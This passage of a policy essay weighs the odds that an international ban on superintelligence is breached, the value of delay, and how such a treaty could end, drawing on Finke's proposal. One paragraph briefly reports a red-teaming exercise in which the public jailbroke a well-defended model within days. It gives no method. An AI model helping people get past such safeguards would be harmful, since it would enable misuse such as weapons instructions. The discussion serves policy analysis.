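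The arithmetic also treats every breach as a catastrophe, but many would fail. A cheat might exceed the ceiling and produce only a slightly better chatbot, or give up after a year. Sabotage, sanctions or a frightened employee might stop others. If other countries stopped half of all breaches in time, and two in five of the rest ended in catastrophe, ten actors with a 1 per cent yearly chance of cheating would have an 82 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years. Neither I nor anyone else has evidence for those fractions, but any plausible ones would give a better chance than the 37 per cent that comes from treating every breach as catastrophic.

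Breaches would also not be independent, because governments would respond to the same news and scientific discoveries. In the extreme case, in which all ten cheat together or none does, the chance of ten years without a breach rises to 90 per cent. But if the ban failed, it would fail everywhere at once. This could easily happen if one government's cheating persuaded the others to start racing. A quick and visible response to the first breach would therefore matter both for stopping the cheat and for keeping the others from following.

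### What delay is worth, and how a ban should end

A ban that eventually fails can still be useful. If each of ten actors has a 1 per cent chance of breaching it each year, it has an even chance of lasting almost seven years. The value of those years depends on whether people use them to make superintelligence safer. On the scale of the earlier example, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 1.1, which is more than a tenth of the prize for building first. If seven years of research cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10, the delay would be worth more than the whole prize.

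Delay also does harm. People will die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure, and Bostrom thinks that stopping technological progress altogether would itself be a catastrophe. Researchers may also learn less about controlling advanced systems if they are not allowed to build any. A ban therefore needs a way to end without anyone breaking it.

Past treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, germ weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had done its job. They mostly say how a dissatisfied member can leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, allowed any member to end it after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice, without a reason. Japan gave notice as soon as it could, and the naval race resumed.

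Finke would judge a condition for relaxing AI limits mainly by how accurately it reflects the danger, then by whether it leaves governments enough independence that they are willing to sign, whether it is easy to verify, and whether it has worked before, in that order. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is perfectly clear, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and developers would spend the final year preparing to race. Waiting until AI causes no serious accidents is also fairly clear, but accidents with today's systems are weak evidence about much more capable ones, and someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause an accident deliberately.

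A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. The panel could instead set specific tests. One might require a very capable model from which nobody could extract harmful answers, such as instructions for a weapon. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a well-defended system, and none broke through on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Passing such a test would be a real achievement, but it would show only that people could not misuse the system, not that the system would obey them.

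Finke would postpone the choice because nobody can yet write a good condition for raising the limits. The limits would apply for five years, while a new organisation worked out when members could safely raise them. Members would then have to agree to its proposal. If they could not, they could extend the limits for another two years or let them end. If they did agree, they would raise the ceiling on computing in steps, so that they could stop if something went wrong.

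This is a sensible order of work, and a government is more likely to sign up for five years than forever. But seven years may be too short. Scher and colleagues expect that making superintelligence safe could take decades, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no time limit. Under Finke's plan, a member that wanted to race could refuse every proposal and wait for the limits to expire. Drafters could instead keep the limits in force until members agreed to lift them. That would protect the ban against impatient governments, but it would also let a single member keep it in place indefinitely, whether out of caution or to hold back its rivals.
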